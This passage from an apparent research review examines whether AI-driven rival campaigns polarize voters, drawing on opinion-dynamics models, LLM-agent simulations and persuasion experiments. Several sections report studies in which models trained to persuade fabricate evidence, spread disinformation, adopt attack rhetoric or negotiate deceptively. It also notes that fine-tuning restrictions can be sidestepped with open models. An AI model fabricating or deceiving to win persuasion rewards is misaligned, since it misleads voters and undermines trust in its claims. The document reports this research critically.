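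The single cluster sometimes drifted from the middle toward one of the sources, although neither had an advantage. An agent at exactly 0 hears both equally often, but an agent at 0.1 hears the right-hand source 62 percent of the time, which on average is enough to move it further right, so a small accidental lean grows. Two campaigns with identical tools could therefore end up with very unequal results. The public would hardly be polarized by any measure, because nearly everyone would have moved to the same side.

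### Moving away from distant views

*Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes* (Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest, 2021) presents an attraction-repulsion model with three main settings. The model assumes that people move toward views near their own and away from distant ones.

Tolerance is the distance at which attraction turns into repulsion. With a tolerance of 0.25, an agent at 0.4 moves toward anyone between 0.15 and 0.65 and away from everyone else. Responsiveness is how far the agent moves, toward or away, as a fraction of the distance between the two opinions. At 0.25, it moves by a quarter of that distance. Exposure controls how often agents with different views interact. At an exposure of 0.1, the chance of an interaction halves with every 0.1 of distance, so agents 0.1 apart interact half the time and agents 0.5 apart only 3 percent of the time. Repulsion is therefore rarer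 than attraction, but it moves agents further each time because the distance is larger.

Axelrod and colleagues measured polarization as the variance of opinions, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when half the agents are at each end of the scale. Variance reflects how far apart the camps are, which Kunievsky's measure does not.

The model had 100 agents whose opinions initially clustered around 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.15 or less, the agents split between the two extremes, and with 0.55 or more they converged. At 0.25, about 80 moderates had gathered in the center after 100,000 steps, or about three years if each agent has one possible contact a day, with about ten extremists on each side. The center then eroded, and after 2.5 million steps, or about 70 years, every agent was at one extreme or the other. At 0.35, about 90 moderates held the center for the whole run. With the other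 settings at their usual values, the outcome changed at a tolerance of about 0.28.

The example of one moderate shows why such a small difference matters. If she starts at 0.5 and hears from an extremist at 0, the message repels her to 0.63. If she next hears from an extremist at 1, she moves back to 0.53, but if she hears from the one at 0 again, she moves to 0.78. At 0.78, with a tolerance of 0.25, she is too far from the other moderates for them to attract her and close enough to the extremists at 1 to join them. With a tolerance of 0.35, the moderates still attract her, and because they greatly outnumber the extremists, they usually draw her back. Each moderate who leaves becomes another extremist who repels the remaining moderates, so polarization starts slowly and then speeds up.

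A few extremists on both sides can help keep moderates in the center, because they repel moderates who drift toward either side. More contact between people who disagree increases polarization if they are intolerant. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.3, moderates remained when exposure was 0.1 or less, but the agents polarized quickly when it was 0.15 or more. Responsiveness mostly affected how quickly the agents polarized.

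After 500,000 steps, Axelrod and colleagues also tried shocks, such as a war or a pandemic, that move everyone in the same direction. A shift of up to 0.15 made no lasting difference. Shifts between 0.2 and 0.7 merged the moderates with one group of extremists, leaving about 80 agents at one end and 20 at the other. This split is less even than 50–50, but the two camps are as far apart as the scale allows. Only a shift of at least 0.75, three-quarters of the scale, brought everyone together.

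A much weaker force reduced polarization more. When agents had a 1 percent chance at each turn of moving back toward their original opinion instead of interacting, polarization fell by roughly half. When the chance was 4 percent or more, polarization rarely rose far above its starting level. Axelrod and colleagues meant this pull to represent economic self-interest, but any stable reason for holding a view would work the same way. Either campaign may find it hard to polarize voters who know what they want from a tax bill.

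### Two campaigns and two people

The agents in this model influence each other, and there are no campaigns. Axelrod and colleagues suggest adding candidates as an extension. The example below adds campaign messages to a model built for contacts between people, and it assumes that every message reaches its recipient.

One campaign argues for a position of 0.1 and the other for 0.9. Two people start at 0.35 and 0.65, and each hears the nearer campaign first and then the farther one. Tolerance and responsiveness are both 0.25.

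The person at 0.35 is exactly 0.25 from the nearer campaign, just within tolerance, so she moves a quarter of that distance toward it, to about 0.29. She is now 0.61 from the farther campaign. If it repels her, she moves a quarter of that distance away, to 0.13. If messages only attract, she moves the same amount toward it, to 0.44. If she ignores it, as under bounded confidence, she stays at 0.29. The other person's moves mirror hers. The gaps in the table are calculated from unrounded positions.

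| Reaction to the farther campaign | Positions after both messages | Gap (0.30 at the start) | Gap after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsion | 0.13 and 0.87 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| No reaction | 0.29 and 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Attraction | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The same symmetric campaigns polarize these two people with repulsion and moderate them with attraction, and more messages strengthen either effect. The order of the campaigns matters less. If each person hears the farther campaign first, the gap after one round is 0.63 with repulsion and 0.22 with attraction.

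Repulsion also gives a campaign a reason not to message its opponents. Suppose that only the campaign at 0.1 sends messages. If messages only attract, the two people's average opinion moves toward the campaign, from 0.50 to 0.40. With repulsion, the average moves away, to 0.54, because the campaign repels its opponent more than it attracts its supporter. If both campaigns noticed this and stopped messaging opponents, the result would be the middle row of the table, where the gap still grows, but much less than in the top row. The top row requires messages to reach opponents, which could easily happen with a television ad or a video that spreads online.

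The tolerance of 0.25 is an assumption, and experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether people show repulsion at all. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, tried to measure the distance at which repulsion begins. They showed 199 Dutch Facebook users short arguments about development aid and tax deals for multinationals, and asked for their opinions before and after. Most people moved toward the argument, but the further it was from their own opinion, the smaller the fraction of that distance they moved. Repulsion appeared to begin only when the argument was about 80 percent of the scale away from the person's opinion, and even there the evidence was weak.

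Under Keijzer and colleagues' average estimates, the nearer campaign moves each of the two people in the example outward by about 0.036 and the farther one moves them back by about 0.034, so both end up within 0.003 of where they started. This result nearly matches the cancellation view, for each person as well as on average. The estimates are imprecise, though, and when the researchers repeated the test with arguments written by other participants, they couldn't distinguish the effect from no effect.

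### How AI could change the settings

AI could raise exposure, since lower costs per message let a campaign write to people it used to skip. At an exposure of 0.1, the person at 0.35 would take in 18 percent of the messages from the campaign at 0.1 and 2 percent of those from the campaign at 0.9. At an exposure of 0.3, she would take in 56 and 28 percent. If distant views repel her, repulsion would account for about a fifth of her outward movement at the lower exposure and about half at the higher one.

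Whether greater exposure would polarize the public depends on tolerance. In the runs by Axelrod and colleagues with tolerance set at 0.3, raising exposure from 0.1 to 0.15 was enough to destroy the moderate majority. Keijzer and colleagues put their own estimates into a simulation of 50 agents and ran it 10,000 times. The agents polarized less when each could hear from a wider range of people. Repulsion occurred too rarely to outweigh attraction.

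AI could also fit messages to the reader's tolerance. Suppose the farther campaign sends the person now at 0.29 a compromise position of 0.5, and keeps its real position of 0.9 for its supporters. The message is within her tolerance, so she moves back to 0.34. If both campaigns do this, the gap ends at 0.32, almost unchanged. Canvassers have always softened their pitch to unsympathetic voters, but AI can do it in writing for every voter. Tailoring seems to make messages more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites four studies with 1,788 people, on subjects such as exercise and charitable giving, in which personalized messages from ChatGPT had more influence than generic ones.

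Tailoring an argument's wording may work even if its position stays the same. Keijzer and colleagues varied the moral language of their arguments, using words about harm and fairness to appeal to the left and words about loyalty, authority and purity to appeal to the right. Their estimates imply that people on either side move toward an argument in their own moral language, however far its position is from theirs. The estimates also imply that strongly right-wing readers move away from an argument in the left's language, even if they already agree with it. But a week later, the wording no longer made a clear difference. An AI system can easily rewrite one argument in both styles.

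If the campaigns in the example move out to harsher positions at 0 and 1, each falls outside the tolerance of its own moderate supporters and pushes them toward the center. With repulsion, the gap after one round is 0.41 instead of 0.73. This would limit a spiral of extremity, but it is probably too optimistic, since people tend to forgive more from their own side. *Co-evolution of groups and opinions in an agent-based model* extends the attraction-repulsion model with separate exposure and influence settings for members of one's own group and for outsiders. If both people in the example had a high tolerance for their own party and a low one for the other, they would move outward again.

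### Checks against real data

Modelers distinguish calibration, which means basing a model's rules and settings on evidence, from validation, which means comparing its results with what actually happened. Flache and colleagues concluded in 2017 that agent-based models could not yet reliably predict particular real cases, partly because small changes in the rules can change the outcome completely, as in the simple example with two people.

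More recent tests have been discouraging. In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) fitted four models, including two with bounded confidence, to earlier rounds of the European Social Survey and used them to predict later rounds. They chose six questions on which opinion had moved noticeably, such as immigration in the United Kingdom and satisfaction with democracy in Finland. None of the models consistently did better than a prediction of no change. Fitting tended to produce settings under which the agents hardly influenced each other, so the models mostly copied the previous round.

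The attraction-repulsion model was not among the four models, and Moor-Smith and Carpentras acknowledge that the method puts models with a lot of randomness at a disadvantage. But the method worked on artificial data from three of the four models, so it alone is unlikely to explain the failure on real data.

The voter model, a simpler rule in which people copy the opinion of someone they are in contact with, may do better. *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (2025) reports success with it on social media data. The paper also notes that researchers often try many settings and keep those that best reproduce the data. A good fit obtained that way is weak evidence for a model unless the model also predicts data not used in the fitting.

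The attraction-repulsion model is hard to apply to elections, particularly because of its timescale. Its most interesting runs last for decades, while a campaign lasts for months, and treating each step as one possible contact per day is only a convenience. If AI multiplied contacts by ten, a 70-year run would shrink to seven years, but nobody has measured how many real messages correspond to one step. Axelrod and colleagues don't offer the model as a forecast.

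All these models also reduce an opinion to a number or a label, so a good argument and a bad one for the same position have the same effect. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents built from large language models could exchange opinions as text instead.

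## Simulations in which language models compete

Language models can write the campaigns' messages in a simulation and play the voters who read them. Some researchers expose one simulated population to two rival campaigns and measure how its opinions change. Others train a model to persuade a simulated audience and measure how the model's messages change.

### Rival campaigns and numerical voters

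In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025) used language models for the two campaigns but represented the public's opinions as numbers. A Red agent spreads misinformation, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, and a Blue agent debunks it. The public is a network of 50 simulated people, each with an opinion between −1 (Blue's view) and 1 (Red's view). At the start, 20 side with Blue, 10 with Red and 20 with neither.

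The agents take turns over 100 rounds. One writes a message, and another language model scores its potency. The people then update their opinions by a bounded-confidence rule. Each agent learns how many followers it gained or lost and can change its approach.

Polarization, measured by the variance of opinions, rose with the rule's confidence threshold, from about 40 percent at a threshold of 0.3 to 70 percent at 0.7 and 80 percent at 0.9. At the highest threshold, nearly nine in ten people ended up firmly on one side or the other. Taken at face value, this means that two competing campaigns polarize people more when people are more willing to listen.

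This is the reverse of what bounded confidence usually does. In Hegselmann and Krause's simulations, a wider threshold produced fewer camps and eventually agreement. The update rule that Qasmi and colleagues printed may explain the difference. When a person with opinion O_n is within the threshold μ of a neighbor with opinion O_m, the neighbor's opinion becomes

O_m + μ(O_m − O_n)

For attraction, the subtraction should be reversed. If O_n is 0.2 and O_m is 0.4, the neighbor should move down toward 0.2, but the printed rule moves it up. The rule also uses μ as both the threshold and the step size, so raising μ from 0.3 to 0.9 lets many more pairs affect each other and triples the effect of each contact.

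| μ | A gap of 0.2 after one contact, as printed | The same gap with the subtraction reversed | Limit on the gap after one contact, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.71 |

The whole scale is only 2 units wide. As printed, the rule would split people into nearby clusters at μ = 0.3 and drive them toward opposite ends at μ = 0.9, even if neither campaign sent any messages. Qasmi and colleagues found this pattern. The program may have been correct and the formula misprinted, and two strong campaigns might also pull people apart under the usual rule. A run without campaigns would have helped show whether the rule or the campaigns caused the pattern, but they report none.

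The contest wasn't symmetric either, because only Blue had a limited budget that strong messages used up, while Red's strongest messages met more rejection. The potency scores were also noisy. When two judges scored the same messages, their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In a shorter test of 50 rounds, Blue made its messages up to 20 percent more potent for the first 20 rounds. Its support peaked at 52 percent, slightly higher than before, and polarization rose sharply during the burst and then slowly fell. This is weak evidence that a surge by one side divides people only temporarily, because the result depends on the same update rule. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), a study of a related game, notes that Qasmi and colleagues did not look for an equilibrium, so we can't infer from the simulation which strategies the two sides would settle on.

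### Rival campaigns and language-model voters

Mehwish Nasim, who co-wrote that simulation, later dealt with several of these problems in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026), which replaces the numbers with 30 language-model agents. Each agent has an age, an occupation, a location, a news habit and a writing style, and it states its opinion in a few sentences. In every round, it reads the opinions of four other agents and any campaign message addressed to it, then rewrites its own opinion. A separate model later converts the texts into numbers from −1 (full rejection of a claim) to 1 (full acceptance).

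A proponent argues for a claim and a challenger argues against it. Each can make 250 deliveries of one message to one agent over 25 rounds, so the average agent gets about eight messages from each side. Eight rounds without deliveries follow. The eight claims range from false (childhood MMR vaccination causes autism) to contested (remote work reduces productivity) to well supported (vaccination has reduced child mortality). For every claim, Nasim and Fay ran the simulation with both campaigns, with each campaign alone and with neither, using the same networks, personas and starting attitudes. Including variations, they ran 992 simulations.

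In the runs without campaigns, the variance of opinion fell by 29 to 45 percent, depending on the claim. The average opinion also moved toward the evidence, by 0.15 toward rejecting the MMR claim and by 0.15 toward accepting the claim about child mortality. Without these runs, a researcher would have credited the campaigns with changes that the agents made by themselves.

Campaigning narrowed opinion further. On all eight claims, every condition with a campaign ended less polarized than the matching run without one. Nasim and Fay argue that this happens because a campaign gives everyone it reaches the same argument and moves the people furthest from it the most. Here, text produces the attraction case from the models of opinion change.

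Equal campaigns on opposing sides nearly canceled out in their effect on average opinion when the claim was contested. The clearest case was the claim that social media is a principal cause of the recent rise in adolescents' mental-health problems. Each campaign alone moved the average by about 0.05 in its own direction, and together they left it almost exactly where it would have been without either.

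Nasim and Fay also divided the agents into two communities by attitude, so the opinion gap between them can be tracked. On the claim that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions, the communities started 0.89 apart. The variance between them fell from 0.20 to 0.13 without campaigns, and fell by between 0.05 and 0.08 more when both sides campaigned. With two communities of equal size, this variance is the square of half the distance between their averages, so the opinion gap ended at about 0.72 without campaigns and roughly 0.5 with them. The spread of opinion within each community hardly changed.

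The two sides' combined effort therefore moderated opinions in this population. The simulation provides much less evidence about escalation, because its design rules most of it out. The budgets were equal and fixed, and Nasim and Fay chose the spending schedules before each run, so neither side could answer an attack by sending more. The recipients were also random.

In a test using the emissions claim, the two sides could differ only in when they spent: early, late or evenly throughout. The proponent gained 0.06 when both sides spent early and 0.03 when both spent late, but 0.15 when it spent early and the challenger spent late. So the proponent does best when it campaigns while the challenger is quiet, and the challenger generally does best when it campaigns at the same time as the proponent. No pair of schedules is an equilibrium, because one side would always prefer to switch.

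That result held in 81 percent of the resamples that Nasim and Fay drew from their data. But the advantage of avoiding the other side's schedule was small, and across all nine pairs of schedules its margin of error just reached zero. When they replayed the same deliveries to numerical voters under bounded confidence, they found a stable outcome in which both sides sent their messages late. If real voters resemble the language-model ones, a campaign that can watch its rival has a reason to react to the rival's timing even when it can't send any extra messages.

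### Campaign models that changed sides

Nasim and Fay checked which side each message argued for and found that the campaign model often did not argue the side it was assigned. Of the messages meant to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism, 97 percent argued that it doesn't. When assigned to argue that 5G networks harm health, the model did so in only 7 percent of its messages. It also supported the claim about vaccination and child mortality in 58 percent of the messages meant to challenge it.

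Some of the contests were therefore not real contests. On MMR, both campaigns tried to debunk the claim for the same audience, so the result shouldn't count as evidence about opposing persuasion. On the three contested claims and on the safety of genetically modified food, each side argued its own case in 76 to 100 percent of its messages. Opinion narrowed on those claims too, so the refusals can't explain the narrowing. But the two campaigns fully opposed each other on only one of the three claims that Nasim and Fay tested on sorted communities, the one about emissions.

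The refusals also complicate the idea of symmetric access, because two parties with identical subscriptions don't have equal tools if the model will write only one party's case. Both campaign agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 with the same budget, yet one of them sometimes worked for its opponent. This inequality probably matters little in a dispute about tax rates. It probably matters a good deal for a party whose message depends on a false claim, though such a party could look for a model that refuses less often.

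### Why artificial voters may agree too easily

Before the main experiment, Nasim and Fay let the agents choose their own opening opinions. Every agent hedged and every opinion came out as exactly zero, which left no polarization to study, so they had to assign the agents differing opinions. Agents this strongly drawn to the middle may return there whatever the campaigns do, so their convergence is poor evidence that real voters would converge.

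In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared this tendency with human behavior. They put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. The participants privately rated their agreement on a six-point scale, posted short messages, chatted with each of the other three and then rated their agreement again. The researchers also built a "digital twin" of each person, a language-model agent that received the person's demographic details, first opinion, reasons and first post. They then let the twins hold the discussion among themselves.

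The people's opinions moved slightly closer together. The standard deviation of private opinion within a group fell by 0.10 points on the scale, compared with 0.34 among twins that ran on the model Llama-3.1-8B. In public posts it fell by 0.08 among people and 0.18 among twins. One participant began by firmly denying that mainstream news organizations do a good job, and still denied it in the last round. That participant's twin wrote that it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

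The twins agreed too much because they moved too far toward whatever their partner said, while people with extreme views mostly kept their views. Agents like these would understate polarization in a simulated election. There would be no stubborn partisans, and repulsion would rarely appear, because an agent that moves toward every argument can't also move away from some of them.

The bias may affect the size of Nasim and Fay's result more than its direction. The people in Chuang and colleagues' groups also converged, and Keijzer and colleagues found only weak signs of repulsion in their Dutch participants. Dividing the simulation's effects by three to correct for the bias would still be rash, because the two studies used different models and settings, and how people behave during a polite half-hour with anonymous strangers is a poor guide to how they react to a campaign.

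Chuang and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning the Llama model, which means training it further, on real participants' messages. Private spread among the twins then fell by 0.06, slightly less than it did among humans. Nobody has yet repeated Nasim and Fay's contest with voters simulated by a model fine-tuned in this way.

The simulation also can't detect affective polarization, because the personas in Nasim and Fay's population have no party and the researchers measured only what each agent thought of the claim.

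The simulated voters also usually run on copies of one model. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites evidence that agents told to argue a particular view drift back toward the model's own biases. Thirty copies will drift toward the same position, which looks like persuasion or consensus but may be neither. As with the older numerical voters, a modest change in the set-up can also reverse the outcome. Among the studies that *Agent-based Modeling* reviews, one found that networks of agents moved toward consensus unless the researchers gave them a confirmation bias, while in another, polarization emerged when thousands of agents formed their own networks.

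### One manipulator on both sides

Even easily swayed agents can polarize if the messages reach the right people. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) simulated a single manipulator whose only goal was to divide the agents. The agents posted and read messages on an artificial network and on networks taken from Reddit and Twitter, where their starting opinions came from the same data. The manipulator took over two, four or six accounts, moved each to the extreme of the side it already leaned toward, and made it post more often.

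Polarization rose higher than in matching runs without manipulation, and it rose faster and further with more accounts. Accounts that never changed their minds raised it much more than accounts that could still be persuaded. The most effective strategy was to alternate between communities on the two sides, picking well-connected members who shared their community's leaning. The effect went in the same direction with three language models and three topics, including remote work.

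Only one actor sends messages here, but they resemble what two campaigns would send if each addressed only its own base. Nasim and Fay's campaigns sent messages to random agents, so each side regularly reached people who disagreed with it, and opinions converged. The contrast suggests that the number of campaigns matters less than whether their messages reach people who disagree with them.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues told each agent how stubborn it was and that stubbornness limits how far opinions move, which may have prevented some of the usual convergence. The agents also reported their opinions as numbers, and each result averages only ten runs. A proper test would keep the same population and change only the targeting.

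The researchers also tested defenses, including one that resembles a rival campaign, in which "contrarian moderator" accounts take the side opposite to most of their neighbors. With no manipulator present, these accounts sometimes increased polarization by exposing moderate users to extreme views. When a manipulator was present, they reduced polarization, and in highly polarized settings they generally reduced it more than neutral moderators did. Encouraging all users to post more also helped, because the manipulator's accounts no longer dominated the conversation. None of the defenses returned polarization to its level without the manipulator.

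### Training a model to win votes

In the simulations above, the campaign models can adapt a message to the situation, but the models stay the same. A campaign could also train its model on the messages that win. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this training changes the content, using two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In the election task, the model reads the biography of a real congressional candidate and writes two short campaign statements, with instructions to be compelling and stay faithful to the biography. Twenty simulated voters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both statements, comment on them and vote. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model only on the statement that the majority preferred. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments. After training on 1,024 candidates, each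 model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new candidates.

The abstract combines results from two different models when it reports a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. The vote gain came from Llama with text feedback, while both increases in harmful content came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only half as many votes. The full election results are as follows.

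| Model and training | Vote share above 50%, against the untrained model | Statements with populist language | Statements with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 26.7% → 30.0% (up 12.5%) | 5.7% → 7.0% (up 22.3%) |
| Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 points | 26.7% → 29.9% (up 11.9%) | 5.7% → 7.2% (up 26.8%) |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 points | 23.0% → 24.5% (up 6.2%) | 5.1% → 6.4% (up 26.2%) |
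| Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | 23.0% → 25.0% (up 8.5%) | 5.1% → 6.4% (up 26.2%) |

Disinformation increased with training in every row, so the mismatch in the abstract doesn't overturn the finding. The absolute increases were small, though: between one and two more statements in every hundred contained disinformation, and more than nine in ten still had none.

El and Zou also define "disinformation" narrowly. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check whether a statement contained any number that was not in the prompt. This check would flag a true statistic from the training data of the model that wrote the statement, but would miss a lie without a number. They tested for populism by looking for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which have long been common in stump speeches.

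The populism result bears more directly on polarization. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution" and mentioned no enemy. After training, its statement for the same candidate referred to "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The model was never told to attack anyone, but it learned to do so because the simulated voters preferred statements that included an opponent.

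This preference persisted when El and Zou changed the audience. The original voters had short biographies, some of them of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Voters in a second set had only an age, sex, education level, income level and urban or rural home. Training on the second set increased populist language by 19 percent on average, while the average change in disinformation was zero. Whether competition for votes makes models invent numbers therefore depends on who the simulated voters are.

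In El and Zou's social media task, the change in disinformation also depended on the model. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation nearly tripled under text feedback, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Llama's share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, even though its posts also became more popular.

Only the sales task involved real people. They preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, which closely matched the simulated customers' preference. This is some evidence that simulated shoppers behave like real ones, but little evidence about voters, who have party loyalties and hear replies from the other side.

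### Selection without a race

No rival adapts in El and Zou's experiment, although they describe a race to the bottom. During training, a statement competes with another draft by the same model. In the final test, the opponent is the untrained model, which does not change in response. The experiment therefore shows selection pressure, in which training makes the model produce more of the language an audience rewards.

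Selection alone could still change both sides of a contest, without either campaign reacting to the other. If two opposing campaigns both used Llama trained with text feedback, their gains would cancel out, and each would still win half the votes on average. But populist language would appear in about 25 of every 100 statements on both sides, up from 23.

Whether the change would stop at 25 is an open question, and answering it would require a second model that learns. If each campaign kept retraining against the other's latest statements, the language could become steadily harsher, or voters could tire of it and reward something else.

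Some AI companies already restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system flagged and rejected the job. The restriction doesn't apply to campaigns that download an open model, as El and Zou did for their main experiment.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Later studies of training for persuasion have mostly not used elections. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model plays the prosecutor and a larger one plays a juror, who states the probability of a conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor may use only a fixed list of evidence, so any claim of evidence that isn't on the list counts as fabrication. This is a much better test than searching for new numbers.

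Wei and colleagues rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how far the juror's belief moved. When jurors began at a 10 percent probability of conviction, training raised the average shift produced by the smaller prosecutor model from 0.49 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also became worse at recognizing their own fabrications, so some of the increase was error rather than deliberate deception.

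The prosecutor used false information most often after training against skeptical jurors, doing so in nearly every trial, compared with 73 percent of trials after training against neutral jurors. If the pattern carries over to politics, a campaign's model trained to persuade the other party's voters would fabricate more than one trained to persuade undecided voters.

Wei and colleagues then added a points penalty for false and coercive tactics. The penalty cut these tactics by more than half, but persuasiveness rose by only about 27 percent, compared with 76 percent for the smaller model in the main experiment. Experiments with people also link persuasiveness to inaccuracy. If the link holds for voters, a campaign that trains its model to be honest gives up an advantage that its rival may keep, so both campaigns have a motive to skip the penalty, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

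These trials have no defense lawyer. An opponent who could point out that a piece of evidence doesn't exist might make fabrication a losing tactic, and this possibility is the most promising argument for the cancellation view. Neither Wei and colleagues nor El and Zou tested it.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models to bargain when one party knows more than the other. Training either party alone made it a stronger and less honest negotiator, although nothing in the reward favored deception. When both trained together, they settled into a one-sided equilibrium that destroyed some of the value they could have shared, so the effects of their training did not cancel out. But bargainers try to persuade each other, whereas campaigns try to persuade a third party who can compare what they say.

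*Evolving Deception* (2026) is closer to a competition for a third party's choice, because its agents bid against each other and revise their strategies as they go. The agents became more deceptive, but more lying did not always win more bids. In bidding over several rounds, the stronger models won 80 percent of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception. When the instructions allowed it, they lied more and won 66 percent of the time. If a campaign's exaggerations were similarly losing it support, its rival would have no reason to match them, which would slow a spiral.

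*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear increase in deception from training. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning that favored a business's interests, the rate of deception rose by only two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Wei and colleagues trained for twice as many steps on a different task, and either difference could explain why the results differ.

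## Experiments with people

In a typical trial of AI persuasion, a person states an opinion, talks with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then states their opinion again.

### How far one conversation moves a voter

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots in three national elections. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a randomly assigned bot that argued for one of the candidates. The researchers instructed the bots to be respectful and rely on facts, and told participants they were talking to an AI.

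Press accounts disagree about which camp moved more. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris when it talked about policy, while the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a larger shift among Harris voters, who moved almost 4 points, than among Trump voters, who moved about 2.3.

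The paper's statistical supplement supports Waldron. Among voters one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average, those who talked to different bots ended up 3.7 points apart. Among voters equally far to the Harris side, the gap was only 2.1 points, or about 3.1 when the bots discussed policy. Each gap combines two effects, since one bot pulls voters toward the other candidate and the other strengthens their existing preference. Even so, Harris voters can hardly have moved 4 points toward Trump if the whole gap was smaller than that.

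The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles who took part before their countries' 2025 elections, bots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Americans were probably harder to persuade because they had made up their minds long before the experiment, especially about Trump.

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later. About a third of each person's immediate change in candidate preference remained. In a simpler comparison of the two groups at the follow-up, the remaining effect was about a quarter of the original and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of the effect probably lasts, but the one-third estimate is uncertain.

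### More claims, less accuracy

A larger British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. It covered 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 participants, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). A tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasion effect. Training a model to persuade made it up to 50 percent more effective. The researchers estimated that a bot combining every advantage would move people by 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they disagreed with it at the start.

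If training matters more than size, symmetric access is somewhat easier to achieve, because a campaign that can't afford the largest model can still come close to its rival's persuasiveness by training a smaller one.

The bot's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Science News reports that a bot told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8.3 points, while one told to present plenty of facts and evidence moved them by almost 11. But when the researchers told GPT-4o to rely on facts, its accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to 60 percent. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election trials, thinks that a bot asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones.

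Lin and colleagues tested how much facts matter by telling the bots not to use them. In Canada, the bots for the two main candidates normally left voters 10 points apart, but with this instruction the gap fell to about 4 points. In Poland it fell from 10 points to about 2. A campaign that stopped its bot from making factual claims would therefore lose most of the bot's effect.

Rival campaigns that use the same model may also differ in accuracy. In all three countries, the bots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, although both had the same instructions to be truthful. One campaign could thus misinform voters more than its rival even if both were equally persuasive.

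Listeners don't seem to correct for this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People also felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones. If voters can't catch a bot's errors themselves, a rival who points them out becomes more valuable, but trials with one persuader don't include such a rival.

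### When only one side has AI

The same study suggests that a campaign would persuade less by relying on people than by using AI. Its human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

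Speed explains most of the advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did exactly as well as debaters who had trained against it. These limits reduced the AI's checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation and its effect by 4.2 points.

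Across the different kinds of persuader, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each additional claim added less. If tripling the claims from 12 to 37 adds about 4 points, adding another 4 would take more than 110 claims in one conversation. In the county data on television ads, each campaign had a reason to keep adding messages, but that reason weakens quickly within a single conversation.

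Most of the AI's advantage over human persuaders also fades. At the follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. So a campaign without AI would be at its greatest disadvantage in the last weeks before a vote.

### Getting voters into the conversation

People in these experiments talk with a chatbot because researchers pay them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked what it would cost a campaign to get people to have the same conversations.

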